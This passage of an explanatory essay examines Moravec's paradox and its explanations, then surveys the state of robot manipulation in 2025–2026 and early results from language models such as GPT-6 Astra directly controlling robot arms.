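Moravec also tried to measure how far behind machines were. He started with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because scientists understood it well and robot vision programs did something similar. He treated it as detecting edges and motion in a million small patches of the image, each with its own fibre in the optic nerve. (These are the same million fibres that LeCun uses for his four-year-old.) A robot vision program needed about 100 calculations for each detection, and the retina seemed to handle about ten images a second:

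1,000,000 patches × 100 calculations × 10 times a second = 10⁹ calculations per second

In 1988, Moravec scaled his estimate for the retina up to the whole brain by multiplying it by 10,000, based on the number of neurons, which gave 10¹³ calculations per second. He later used volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina, and this raised the estimate to 10¹⁴ (Moravec, 2004, *Robot Predictions Evolution*). The neuron ratio is less certain than it sounds, since *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3* (Moravec, 1998) gives the retina 100 million neurons and the brain 100 billion, a ratio of only 1,000. The higher ratio presumably leaves out the retina's light-sensitive cells.

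The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith reviewed Moravec's calculation for a funder of AI research. Carlsmith (2020) writes in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain* that the retina does much more than Moravec assumed, such as anticipating motion and adapting to different levels of light. Neural networks that predict the retina's output need 10¹³ to 10¹⁴ calculations per second, as much as Moravec allowed for the entire brain, although they may use more computation than necessary. The method's estimates for the brain range from 10¹² to 10²⁰ calculations per second, depending on the starting figure and on whether one scales up by neurons, connections, weight or energy. Moravec (2000) himself called the step from retina to brain a "risky extrapolation" in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*.

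Despite all this uncertainty, Moravec's conclusion that robot researchers lacked the computing power for real-time vision until about 1990 still holds. Their computers did about a million calculations per second, a thousand times too few for even his modest version of the retina, and no program, however clever, could make up the difference. Computers were getting cheaper all that time, but laboratories mostly spent the savings on smaller machines rather than faster ones. Chess and algebra were within reach of these machines because they need far less data.

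This gives a second explanation of the paradox, which is more optimistic than the evolutionary one because computers keep getting faster. Moravec used that trend to draw up a schedule for robots in 1991.

| Years | Comparable animal | What the robot can do |
|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | Reptile | Follow fixed programs for many physical jobs |
| 2010–2020 | Small mammal | Learn from "pain" and "pleasure" signals |
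| 2020–2030 | Monkey | Rehearse a task in a simulation before doing it |
| 2030–2040 | Human | Reason about what the simulation contains |

Moravec's robot with the intelligence of a small mammal learns by association, much like Lind's simulated raven. His monkey-level robot has a world model, so before cooking beef Stroganoff in an unfamiliar kitchen, it would practise in simulation until its elbow stopped hitting the cabinet.

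The hardware arrived on time. Moravec expected a $10,000 computer to reach 10¹³ calculations per second by about 2020 or 2030, and Carlsmith lists a graphics card at about that price that could do up to 10¹⁴ in 2020. But the robots are late. Nobody had a machine in 2010 that could do almost any simple chore, so a lack of computing power can't have been the only obstacle. Carlsmith points out that such forecasts tend to leave out training, during which a learning system has to run an enormous number of times and needs data to learn from.

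Reasoning comes last in the table only for robots. Moravec expected the rest of the AI industry to develop reasoning programs separately in the meantime and make them "quite superhuman". Engineers could then connect them to a robot's simulator. He would not have been surprised by machines that use language fluently and prove theorems before any robot can cook. His forecast gives little support to LeCun's order claim, even though LeCun uses the paradox to argue for it.

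### Brooks's timetable

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist at MIT, argued for building animal-level abilities first in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990). He based this on how long different abilities took to evolve. The dates below are his, and the last column shows how much of the history of life had passed by each date.

| Event | Years ago | History of life already past |
|---|---|---|
| Single-celled life | 3.5 billion | 0% |
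| Photosynthetic plants | about 2.5 billion | 29% |
| Fish and other vertebrates | 550 million | 84% |
| Mammals | 250 million | 93% |
| Immediate predecessors of great apes | 18 million | 99.5% |
| Humans in roughly their present form | 2.5 million | 99.93% |
| Writing | under 5,000 | 99.9999% |

Brooks concluded that language, expert knowledge and reason must be "all rather simple" once a creature can move around and sense a changing world well enough to survive and reproduce.

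The evolutionary timetable doesn't support this explanation very well. Five-sixths of evolutionary history passed before vertebrates appeared, and most of that time was spent evolving single cells, which a robot doesn't need. Photosynthesis took about a billion years to appear, but nobody concludes that solar panels are harder to build than a chess program. How long a trait took to evolve depends on chance, the environment and what helped organisms reproduce, as well as on how hard the problem was.

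Brooks saw that the same dates could support the opposite conclusion. Progress became very fast once evolution had produced symbols, so perhaps symbols were the key invention and engineers can start there. This is essentially the case for language-first AI, made 30 years earlier. He replied that robots that relied on symbols performed worse than his own, which were grounded in the physical world through their sensors and motors. That was a fair reply in 1990, but it depends on a comparison between robots of the time, which needs repeating whenever symbol-based robots improve.

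One of Brooks's robots, Herbert, wandered around offices collecting empty soda cans from people's desks. No part of its program sent commands to any other part. When the wheels stopped, the arm started searching, and when something broke an infrared beam between the fingers, the hand closed, so Herbert would also take a can that a person handed to it. Brooks wrote that "the world is its own best model", meaning that a robot should keep looking at the world instead of predicting it. He agreed with LeCun about where to start but rejected the world model that LeCun thinks is essential.

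The title of Rodney Brooks's "Elephants Don't Play Chess" comes from his answer to people who kept asking what his robots couldn't do. He thought it unfair to say that an elephant has no intelligence worth studying just because it doesn't play chess. The same defence could apply to a language model that can't pick up a cup.

### How much evolution can pass on

Moravec's explanation also requires a billion years of experience to fit into what parents pass to their children, which can't hold much information. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and made it central to a 2019 critique of the idea that brains learn everything from experience. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ nucleotides. Each is one of four chemical letters and so carries two bits, which gives the whole genome a capacity of about 0.75 gigabytes. Carlsmith's full report for Coefficient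 Giving quotes Zador's upper limit of about one gigabyte and notes that Moravec had made a similar point in *Mind Children*.

The human brain has at least 10¹⁴ connections between neurons. Storing one bit for each would take nearly 17,000 human genomes. By Moravec's 1998 figures, an insect has a genome of a few hundred million bits and about 100,000 neurons. That gives a few thousand bits per neuron, which is enough to specify the wiring. A human has only about 0.06 bits per neuron. Moravec concluded that the human brain consists largely of regular structures, which learning then shapes.

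That is hard to reconcile with the idea that evolution has encoded a billion years of detailed experience in the brain. Evolution can't have passed on knowledge of how cups, branches and wet stones behave. Zador thinks it passes on compact rules for wiring a brain, which let an animal learn very quickly. Such a rule may explain why a newly hatched chick or a human infant expects a hidden object to still exist.

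A gigabyte of good rules could still be very valuable, since it took an immense amount of trial and error to produce. But if Zador is right, engineers would have to copy only a good starting structure and then give it enough experience to train it. They would also need to do this only once. As Moravec noted in 1998, each animal has to learn for itself, but a factory can train one robot and copy the result into all the others.

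### Narayanan's two missing boxes

Before the paradox had its name, Newell (1983), in *Intellectual Issues in the History of Artificial Intelligence*, called it a myth that higher reasoning is easy to automate and the abilities we share with animals are hard. In January 2026, Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, objected in *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of tasks, measure how hard each one is for people and for machines, and plot the two measures against each other. Researchers have instead collected memorable examples, and Narayanan thinks these come from only half of the possible combinations of difficulty for people and machines.

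| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Judging how bright a picture is, playing tic-tac-toe | Playing soccer |
| **Hard for people** | Searching the web | Predicting stock prices, picking hit songs |

Programmers solve thousands of problems every day that are easy for both people and machines, and nobody writes a paper about them. Few serious researchers work on problems that are hard for both, because there is so little progress to report. Soccer, which is easy for people but hard for machines, is interesting because people show that it is possible. Web search, which is hard for people but easy for machines, is interesting because it is so useful. Anyone who looks only at these last two kinds of problems will find that whatever is easy for people is hard for machines and vice versa.

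The effect can be strong enough to reverse the truth. Suppose there are 800 tasks in the world, and that difficulty for people and difficulty for machines mostly go together. Researchers discuss 90% of the tasks in the interesting boxes and 10% of the others. (All these numbers are invented.)

| | All tasks | Tasks that researchers discuss |
|---|---|---|
| Easy for both | 300 | 30 |
| Easy for people, hard for machines | 100 | 90 |
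| Hard for people, easy for machines | 100 | 90 |
| Hard for both | 300 | 30 |
| Correlation | +0.5 | −0.5 |

For a symmetrical table like this, the correlation is the product of the two boxes where people and machines agree, minus the product of the two where they differ, divided by the square of half the total. For all tasks that is (300 × 300 − 100 × 100) / 400² = 0.5. For the discussed tasks it is (30 × 30 − 90 × 90) / 120² = −0.5. A researcher who saw only the discussed tasks would firmly believe in the paradox, even though the opposite is true across all tasks.

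This is a good argument against LeCun's broad version of the paradox, but a much weaker one against what Moravec wrote in 1988. He said that particular skills of a one-year-old were harder to give a computer than particular adult ones, and the example of tic-tac-toe doesn't refute that. The true correlation is also unknown, because there is no natural way to count tasks. Judging how bright a picture is, for example, could count as one task or a thousand.

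Narayanan also criticises the forecast, and computer vision is a strong example for his case. People used to cite it alongside robotics as proof of the paradox, but they stopped after about 2012, when neural networks running on graphics processors suddenly became much better at recognising objects in photographs. The main ideas behind those networks dated from the 1980s, before *Mind Children* came out. In 1991 Moravec listed neural nets among the well-publicised fads that produce a few showcase demonstrations and then get stuck on real problems.

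But computer vision had been held back largely by a lack of computing power, as Moravec's retina calculation implied. This counts against his evolutionary explanation and in favour of his other one. Vision also isn't completely solved, since V-JEPA 2 still does little better than chance at detecting when one solid object passes through another.

### Open-ended reasoning since January

Narayanan also thinks the paradox makes people too confident about machine reasoning. In his view, machines reason well only in closed domains such as chess, where the rules are complete. He wrote that reasoning good enough to replace human experts in open-ended fields such as law or scientific research was "still very much unsolved".

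Later results have weakened the claim about closed domains. Players of ARC-AGI-3 games must work out the rules themselves, and by September the best model was doing so and winning. Narayanan could still call the games closed because they are small and tidy, but not because anyone had supplied the rules. By June, even LeCun accepted that language models work for mathematics and coding. None of this tests whether a machine can replace a lawyer or a laboratory scientist.

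Narayanan himself suggests that reasoning may be limited by a lack of verifiers, meaning quick and reliable ways to tell whether an answer is right. Mathematics and coding both fit this suggestion. If someone writes a proof in a suitable formal language, a computer can check every step. A computer can also test whether a program runs, though it can't as easily test whether people want the program. Nobody can check large numbers of legal arguments that way. Narayanan also suggests that machines can't go far beyond what people already know. That may hold for medicine, where new knowledge often has to come from patients, but it matters less in mathematics, where a proof needs no new observations.

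### Other explanations for the same pattern

If verifiers matter so much, the pattern Moravec noticed may depend more on how machines learn than on how long ago a skill evolved. The main explanations for the pattern lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | Machines should do well at | Machines should do badly at |
|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary age | Skills that only humans have, such as language and algebra | Skills that people share with other animals |
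| Computing power | Whatever current computers are fast enough for | Whatever needs more calculation than they can do in time |
| Recorded data | Tasks that have left many examples, such as writing and labelling photographs | Tasks that leave few records, such as judging how hard to squeeze |
| Automatic checking | Proofs, programs and games with a score | Legal argument, and advice that takes years to prove right |
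| Ease of simulation | Board games, and movement over hard ground | Handling cloth, food and liquids |

Evolutionary age poorly predicts whether machines would master object recognition or language first. Recognising objects is a far older ability than language, yet machines became good at recognising them in photographs several years before they could write a decent page. Data and computing power explain that order better, since both abilities depended on large collections of examples and fast graphics processors.

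Recorded data can't fully explain which skills machines learn easily either. AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program, became superhuman at Go without studying any human games. It played about five million games against itself, which was possible because a computer can simulate Go perfectly and tell who won. Conversely, a large quantity of data isn't enough on its own. V-JEPA 2 learned from an enormous amount of video and still has a poor understanding of solid objects.

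ARC-AGI-3 is an even better test. Its games depend on core knowledge, which is about as ancient as any mental ability. By Moravec's reasoning, AI should have taken a long time to beat them, but it took only months. The games run on a computer and show when a level is complete, so this fast progress fits the explanations based on checking and simulation.

Simulation and scoring are difficult to separate, because a simulator usually comes with a score. Mathematics helps separate them, since a computer can check a proof without simulating anything physical. Driving also helps, because a simulator can provide plenty of practice but can't easily tell whether other drivers would have found a manoeuvre rude. A commenter on Narayanan's essay points out that machine learning works better on e-sports than on ordinary sports, because there is more data, the game limits what players can do, and every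 variable is available. Soccer in a video game could be compared with soccer on grass. The tactics are similar and the human skill of kicking a ball is equally old in both cases, so if a machine wins on the screen and fails on the grass, the age of tactical thinking can't be the reason.

For robots, the most informative comparison is between legs and hands. Animals have been moving around and seizing things for hundreds of millions of years, so evolutionary age gives little reason to expect either skill to be much easier than the other. If progress depends on how well a task can be simulated, walking should improve well before handling soft or slippery objects, because a simulator can represent a foot on a hard floor much more accurately than a hand in a bag of laundry.

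Age may still matter indirectly. Moravec observed that people fail to appreciate skills that everyone has. People also don't write these skills down, photograph them or set exams in them, so an ancient skill tends to leave few records and no set of correct answers. Evolutionary age would then predict which tasks are hard for machines, but only until someone collects the missing data. Researchers could test this by recording an old skill, including what the fingers feel, on the scale on which people have recorded text and photographs. If robots then learn the skill about as readily as networks learned to recognise objects, its age was not the obstacle. If they still fail, Moravec's explanation will look much more plausible than it does now.

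## Why robot hands lag behind chatbots

By early 2026, robots were delivering meals and carrying goods around warehouses for paying customers, but most robots that could load a dishwasher or spread peanut butter were still in laboratories. Both kitchen tasks require manipulation, which in robotics means moving and changing objects by touching them. Part of the difficulty is physical and would affect any machine, however it learned. The rest comes from a shortage of recordings for robots to learn from.

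### Friction, soft objects and delay

Suppose a robot lifts a cup by squeezing it between two fingers. If each finger presses with a force N, friction at that finger can support a weight of up to μN, where μ depends on how slippery the two surfaces are. The cup stays up only if

2μN ≥ mg

Here m is the mass of the cup and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. A 300-gram cup weighs about 2.9 newtons. If it is dry and μ is 0.6, each finger must press with about 2.5 newtons. If it is wet and μ falls to 0.2, each finger must press three times as hard, which could crumple a paper cup. A camera can't measure μ or see how full a lidded cup is, so a robot that relies on sight has to guess how hard to squeeze. People guess too, but they tighten their grip when they feel the cup begin to slip.

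The fingers also hide the surfaces they touch, so the camera often has its worst view at the moment of contact. Soft objects are even harder to handle because they change shape when the robot touches them. In *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity* (September 2025), Brooks quotes the roboticist Benjie Holson, who points out that a wooden block can rest on any of six sides but a towel can bunch up in countless ways.

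A robot also has very little time to react. A dropped cup falls 5 centimetres in a tenth of a second and 44 centimetres in three tenths. V-JEPA 2's arm took 16 seconds to choose each movement, far too slow to catch one. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a much faster model that can pick out key moments, such as when to stop pouring coffee. The model's average error is about a second, which is long enough to overfill a cup.

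### How errors multiply

Most chores consist of many small steps. If a robot succeeds at each step 99% of the time, and the steps are independent, it completes a 100-step chore only about 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰).

LeCun used the same formula in 2024 to argue that language models were doomed. In both cases, it ignores the possibility of correcting mistakes. A robot that drops a sponge, for example, can pick it up again. If the robot notices and fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes, its effective success rate per step rises to 99.9%, and it finishes the job 90% of the time. The formula still fits kitchen robots better than language models, because a robot can't fix a broken glass, while a language model can easily delete a bad line of code.

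Moving around is easier for a robot than handling objects. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a survey for the research group Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) write that a robot can be 10 centimetres off when it crosses a room, but not when it reaches for a glass. A robot that drifts off course can usually correct itself before it hits anything. It also doesn't have to manage a grip, and movement skills learned in simulation carry over to the real world more reliably than handling skills do.

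### From camera image to gripper movement

Many of the leading systems for manipulation are vision-language-action models. A model of this kind starts as a network for vision and language, and its developers train it further on robot demonstrations until it can output movements. In use, it works roughly like this:

aₜ = π(oₜ, sₜ, ℓ)

The network π receives the latest camera images oₜ, the robot's current joint positions sₜ and an instruction ℓ, such as "put the watering can into the green bin". It outputs aₜ, numbers specifying how the arm and gripper should move over the next moment. The motors carry out the movement, the cameras take new pictures, and the cycle repeats.

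Unlike LeCun's planner, a vision-language-action model goes straight from the situation to the action. Its design doesn't require it to predict the action's result, although it may learn to do so internally. In this respect it is more like Lind's simulated raven, but it learns mainly by imitating people rather than from rewards.

The network first learns from text and images, which teach it what a watering can looks like and what "bottom shelf" means. It then learns from demonstrations, in which a person operates a robot by remote control, often repeating one task hundreds of times, as Holson explains in Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*. Software records the camera images and the robot's movements, and training adjusts the network until it produces similar movements when given similar images. Developers usually pool recordings of many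 tasks, then train the network a little more on the job they want done.

This broad training seems to help. Rivière and Denain describe a comparison by the Toyota Research Institute, which ran 1,800 trials on real robots and 47,000 in simulation. A broadly trained model matched or beat single-task models on nearly all the tasks.

For longer jobs, Google DeepMind adds a second model. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots*, explains that Gemini Robotics ER 2, a vision-and-language model, plans the steps and checks progress while a vision-language-action model moves the robot. LeCun's example of the trip from New York to Paris is compatible with this arrangement, in which a separate network handles the lowest levels of the plan. Both models build on a network that learned from language, so the arrangement is also a form of language-first AI.

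### The 100,000-year data gap

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at Berkeley, thinks robots lag behind chatbots mainly because they have so little data to learn from. In The Robot Report's *Why humanoid robots aren’t advancing as fast as AI chatbots* (2025), he estimates that one person would need about 100,000 years to read the text on the internet. Robots have nothing like that much recorded experience, and he calls the difference the "100,000-year data gap". A person reading 250 words a minute, day and night, for that long would read about 13 trillion words, which is roughly the scale of the training text that LeCun assumes.

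The figure measures how much recording is needed, about 880 million hours, rather than how long collecting it would take. If 10,000 operators each recorded 2,000 hours a year, they would finish in 44 years. That is still very slow, but paying for more operators would shorten it.

There is also no good reason to treat an hour of robot movement as equal to an hour of reading. By LeCun's count in bytes, a robot with human eyes would need about a year and a half of continuous recording, not 100,000 years, to collect as much data as a language model's training text. Goldberg expects robots to need even more data than language models because handling objects is more complex. He may be right, but we can't tell from reading time. More usefully, he points out that roboticists lack recordings that match what a robot senses with the movement it should make next.

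| Source of data | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Operating robots by remote control | Records the robot's exact movements | Eight hours of tedious work produce eight hours of data |
| Videos of people | Huge numbers already exist | They don't record exact movements, and it is hard to recover depth from flat pictures |
| Simulation | Produces practice cheaply, and works well for running and backflips | Has worked badly for skilled use of the hands |
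| Robots doing paid work | Customers cover the cost | The robot has to be good enough to sell first |

Goldberg favours the last of these. He wants engineers to use conventional methods to get robots working well enough to sell, then let them collect data on the job, as Waymo's driverless taxis and Ambi Robotics' package sorters do.

Simulation may be more useful for robot hands than he suggested in 2025. According to 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026), DeepMind now uses its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon to build simulated copies of real scenes and generate thousands of variations for robots to practise in. But DeepMind combines these with real demonstrations, and it is unclear how much the simulated practice contributes.

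### Brooks and the sense of touch

Figure and Tesla rely heavily on video to train their humanoid robots. Tesla's workers wear helmets and backpacks with five cameras while they fold T-shirts and pick things up. Brooks thinks this can't work, because video leaves out most of what people use to control their hands. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 receptors that respond to light pressure, around 1,000 of them at the tip of each finger. Some nerve endings detect the tiny vibrations of an object beginning to slip, and sensors in the muscles and tendons measure stretch and force.

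His best evidence is a pair of videos from a Swedish laboratory. In the first, a woman takes a match out of a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, with her fingertips anaesthetised, she repeatedly fails to pick up a match, fumbles to turn it the right way round, and takes about four times as long.

Brooks also argues more generally that touch lacks the kind of recording technology that let networks learn to transcribe speech, label photographs and write prose. Engineers had spent decades developing ways to record sound and images, and people had spent millennia developing writing. The resulting recordings already kept what a human listener, viewer or reader needs. Without such technology for touch, nobody can collect a large archive of it. He concludes that humanoids with even minimal dexterity are more than ten years from being profitable. Brooks has a stake in this too, because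 his company makes warehouse robots on wheels and has had to explain to investors why it doesn't make humanoids.

The match experiment supports a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. The woman still lit the match with numb fingertips, although much more slowly and less surely, and she could still feel forces in the rest of her hand and arm. Cameras may therefore be enough for a robot to do many delicate jobs slowly and unreliably, which is close to what recent results show.

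### The Robot Olympics

Holson, who works with Brooks, proposed 15 tasks that any eight-year-old can do but that he thought were beyond the robots of 2025. He divided them into five events, with a bronze, silver and gold task in each. Within months, the robotics company Physical Intelligence had attempted most of them with its vision-language-action model π0.6, in most cases collecting less than nine hours of data per task. The company reports the results in *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025).

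| Event | Hardest task completed under the rules | Medal |
|---|---|---|
| Full body | Go through a self-closing door with a lever handle | Gold |
| Laundry | Turn a sock inside out | Silver |
| Basic tools | Use a key | Gold |
| Fingertips | Pick up mess with a dog-waste bag | Silver |
| Wet and slippery | Wash a greasy pan | Gold |

The company blames its gripper for the two missing golds. The gripper was too wide to fit inside a shirt sleeve, and it could peel an orange only with a tool, which broke the rules.

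These robots had no force sensors. Holson had expected that using a key and spreading peanut butter would require them, and he told Scientific American that he had "wildly underestimated" what was possible with cameras and simple grippers. Their success is the clearest evidence against Brooks's claim that visual data can't be enough. But the robots succeeded in only 52% of attempts on average, completing 72% of the steps, so a medal doesn't show that a robot can do a task reliably.

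Physical Intelligence also trained a standard vision-and-language network on the same tasks without the earlier robot training. It never succeeded, and completed 9% of the steps on average. This supports the more modest half of the insufficiency claim, since extensive training on text and images did not enable the network to learn a working skill from a few hours of demonstrations. The experiment did not test a network with extensive robot training and no language, so it can't show how much language contributes. The nine hours also don't include the data used to train π0.6, so they are not evidence that Goldberg's gap has closed.

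### Demonstrations, reliability and transfer

A video of a robot opening a lock proves only that the robot opened it once. To show that the robot is reliable, its makers have to count successes and failures over many attempts. To show that its skill transfers, they have to test it with locks, rooms or objects that were not in its training. A robot can do well by one of these standards and badly by another. In the Robot Olympics, the robot turned the key the right way without looking at the keyhole, and Rivière and Denain suspect that it had trained on those particular locks.

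Their survey, published in February 2026, takes reliability, speed, cost and transfer into account in placing 14 tasks at five stages.

| Stage | Handling objects | Navigation |
|---|---|---|
| Early research: only fragments of the task shown | Cooking simple meals, assembling IKEA furniture | – |
| Significant limits in lab: some skills shown, under severe constraints | Cleaning a kitchen, watering plants, taking out the trash, connecting cables inside a PC, inserting small objects | – |
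| Validated in lab: most of the task works in controlled conditions | Folding laundry, tidying a bedroom, sorting packages | – |
| Pilot deployment: real use within narrow limits | – | Delivering food, transporting a person inside a building |
| Production deployment: proven commercial value | Picking varied items in a warehouse | Underwater inspection |

All three navigation tasks were in real use, but of the 11 tasks that involve handling objects, only warehouse picking was. Amazon's Vulcan, a fixed arm, handles items ranging from books to bags of sweets at close to human speed, and roboticists told Rivière and Denain that such systems succeed more than 99% of the time. But Amazon can arrange the warehouse around the arm. Vulcan works in an area without people and calls for help when it gets stuck.

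Laundry and tidying were the most advanced household tasks. Physical Intelligence reported 95% success on T-shirts and shorts and 75% on harder items such as jeans. A robot from DYNA Robotics folded more than 850 napkins in 24 hours with 99.4% success and no human help, and the company's robots later folded 200,000 towels for commercial customers. But towels and napkins vary little, so folding them is closer to warehouse picking than to folding a family's laundry.

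Kitchen work was harder. Figure's humanoid could load a dishwasher, add detergent and start it, but it had loaded only larger items, not forks or knives. Other robots could wipe surfaces or put things away, but none could do the whole cleanup. Robots had grilled meat that people had cut up, but no general-purpose robot had made pasta or a salad. The best attempt at assembling furniture was a Berkeley robot that held one type of plank in place while a person put in the screws.

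Rivière and Denain consider transfer the main bottleneck and speed a lesser one. Robots were typically three to ten times slower than people, but slow laundry may not bother someone who is out all day.

### Gemini Robotics and the Mercedes test

By July 2026, robots could do some things that roboticists had recently considered out of reach. In September 2025, Goldberg said that no robot could change a light bulb. According to humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*, a humanoid running DeepMind's model unscrewed a bulb in 92% of attempts and installed one in 36%. The gap makes sense because the robot has to line up the thread before it can screw a bulb in. The same robot tied a trash bag in 44% of attempts and sealed a ziplock bag in 40%.

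The next version, Gemini Robotics 2.5, followed on 10 November. DeepMind tested it on more than 200 tasks, and 智东西 reports some of the success rates.

| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging mug and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan | 0% | 52% |
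| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

This is rapid progress, although the scores of zero may exaggerate it. Gemini Robotics 2 scored 32% on a dustpan task in July, so the November comparison must have used a different task, robot or baseline. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* claims "human-level dexterity", which is hard to reconcile with a robot that fails in more than half of its attempts to fold trousers.

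The best-known result comes from two Mercedes-Benz factories, in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. Gasgoo's *Google Upgrades Robot “Brain,” Mercedes-Benz Plant Tests Achieve 96% Success Rate* (2026) describes an Apollo 2 humanoid picking loose metal brackets out of a bin and placing them in the right containers. One model tracked the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and five-fingered hands. The robot succeeded 96% of the time.

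Loose brackets lie at all angles and partly hide one another, so this is an achievement for a humanoid on a working production line. But the brackets are rigid, and the job stays the same. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) notes that DeepMind did not disclose the number of trials, how long they took or how fast the line was moving. If the 96% applies to each bracket, the robot would get all ten brackets in a set right only about two-thirds of the time. Warehouse arms already exceed 99%, and Mercedes still treats the project as a proof of concept.

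The test provides less evidence about transfer. The head of Apptronik, which makes the robot, told 智东西 that the model improved greatly after a few weeks of extra training and lost little performance when it moved to the real line. But the model was doing the same job in the factory as in the practice setting. Parada reports a different kind of transfer, in which a smaller Gemini model adapts to a new two-armed robot with a few hours of data, typically fewer than 200 examples. This is very useful for engineers, but a household robot must be able to handle a new object, such as a saucepan, without 200 examples.

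### Unfamiliar homes

The best evidence of transfer to homes comes from an older Physical Intelligence model, π0.5, which learned from data collected in about 104 homes. According to Rivière and Denain, it could put clothes in a laundry basket and make a bed in homes it had never seen, nearly as well as a model trained in those same homes. π0.5 often failed on the first try. Its successor, π0.6, folded 50 unfamiliar items of laundry in a new home.

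These results count against LeCun's broader complaint, repeated in October 2026, that no robot does a task without training for it. The robots had trained for tidying and folding, but not in those rooms or with those clothes. A ten-year-old who clears an unfamiliar table has also had years of practice with plates. LeCun's example still holds for the dishwasher, because by February Figure had not shown that its robots could do that task in new kitchens. Rivière and Denain found no tests of how robots cope with dried food instead of fresh, or with a dishwasher that is already nearly full.

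Ticong (2026), in *Humanoid Robot Hype Meets an 88% Household Task Fail Rate*, reports a much bleaker figure from Stanford's AI Index, that robots fail at about 88% of household tasks. That average depends heavily on which tasks and robots it includes, so it doesn't contradict 95% success on T-shirts. Better measurements take a lot of equipment and labor, because each trial ties up a real robot and someone has to reset the room afterward. RoboArena tries to share this work among volunteers, who compare pairs of robot models. According to itcanthink, in *What Do Robotics Leaderboards Tell Us About The State of Robot Learning?*, some teams often left their assigned comparisons unfinished. Until more independent groups test robots in ordinary homes, most success rates will come from the companies that make the robots or their software.

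## Language models in direct control of robots

Until the summer of 2026, language models mostly helped robots by listing steps. Williams (2026), in *OpenAI’s Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*, gives the example of SayCan, a Google system from 2022. Its language model could list the steps for cleaning up a spill, such as finding a rag and going to the spill, but other software had to move the robot. Holson, who devised the Robot Olympics, told Scientific American that putting the steps for making tea in order is the easy part.

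Language models did badly when they controlled robots directly. In January 2026, *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents*, by Tsui, Fang and Hwu, reported success rates of 85% or more on simulated tasks, but the simulator gave the agent information that a real robot wouldn't have. In July, Anthropic found that newer models directly controlling a simulated arm were better than older ones at reaching and grasping objects but finished at most 5.5% of the tasks.

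OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September. The launch highlighted its skill at using computers and building 3D models, which made people wonder whether it could also control a robot. Within about a week, an OpenAI employee had connected it to a cheap robot arm and some brushes, and by the fifth attempt it had painted a good likeness of the Golden Gate Bridge.

### One cycle of control

Astra can control a robot in two ways. It can state where the gripper should go next, or it can write a program that calculates the movements. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, mostly tested the first way, on a two-armed robot in a simulator called RoboDojo. Each turn goes like this:

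1. The model receives pictures from three cameras, one on the robot's head and one on each wrist, and the current position of both grippers.
2. It writes a short note about what it sees and chooses a target of up to 14 numbers. Each arm has three numbers for position, three for angle and one for how far the gripper is open.
3. Ordinary geometric software, which has learned nothing, works out how the joints must turn. It rejects the target if the arm can't reach it.
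4. The robot moves. The model gets new pictures and a report of how far the gripper ended up from the target, and chooses again.

Nobody tells the model how far away anything is, so it has to judge distances from the pictures. It gets up to 100 turns.

In one test, Astra had to pick up a pair of scissors after the experimenters had reversed the coordinates without explaining this. On its fourth turn, it tried to move towards the scissors. The wrist camera then showed the near edge of the table, and Astra recorded that its "forward/back estimate was reversed". The software rejected its next target as out of reach, but by the twelfth turn Astra was making small sideways corrections above the hinge. On the seventeenth, it detected that the gripper had closed on something and lifted a few millimetres to check its hold. By the nineteenth, it had lifted the scissors into the air.

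Astra could see the permitted range of each coordinate, which was also reversed and may have given it a hint. It also failed four of the eight attempts with reversed coordinates. But LeCun's formula, (1 − e)ⁿ, leaves out the kind of correction Astra made.

A program written by a language model can act quickly without further input from the model. When Zhang and colleagues asked Astra to play a simulated piano, it wrote a controller that sent new commands to two robot hands 20 times a second.

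### The RoboDojo ranking

Williams correctly reported that Astra was briefly the top-rated model on RoboDojo, ahead of specialised robot models such as Physical Intelligence's π0.5, but its success rate was low. Zhang and colleagues gave Astra 50 attempts at each of 42 simulated tasks, and it succeeded 22.5% of the time. DM0.5, the best of the 40 specialised models on the public leaderboard, succeeded 19.3% of the time.

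| Kind of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Varied objects and layouts | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Many steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |

Astra completed an equation with the right symbol in 40% of attempts, while the specialised models never did. In a mahjong task, Astra could pick out the tile that matched its opponent's but never completed the move. One specialised model succeeded 90% of the time.

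The comparison is slightly unfair to the specialised models, because Astra also received a written description of each task and how the benchmark scores it. But the descriptions can't account for the whole result, because GPT-5.5 had the same descriptions and software and succeeded 0.9% of the time.

Another widely quoted RoboDojo score for the same model, 81.9%, comes from SenseTime's *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026), which tested Astra on 12 simulated benchmarks under more generous rules. Before each test, Astra could study the demonstrations that specialised models train on and write notes and programs for itself. It could also take up to ten times the usual number of steps. The extra steps roughly tripled its success rate on RoboDojo, so it would have scored about 27% with the usual limit.

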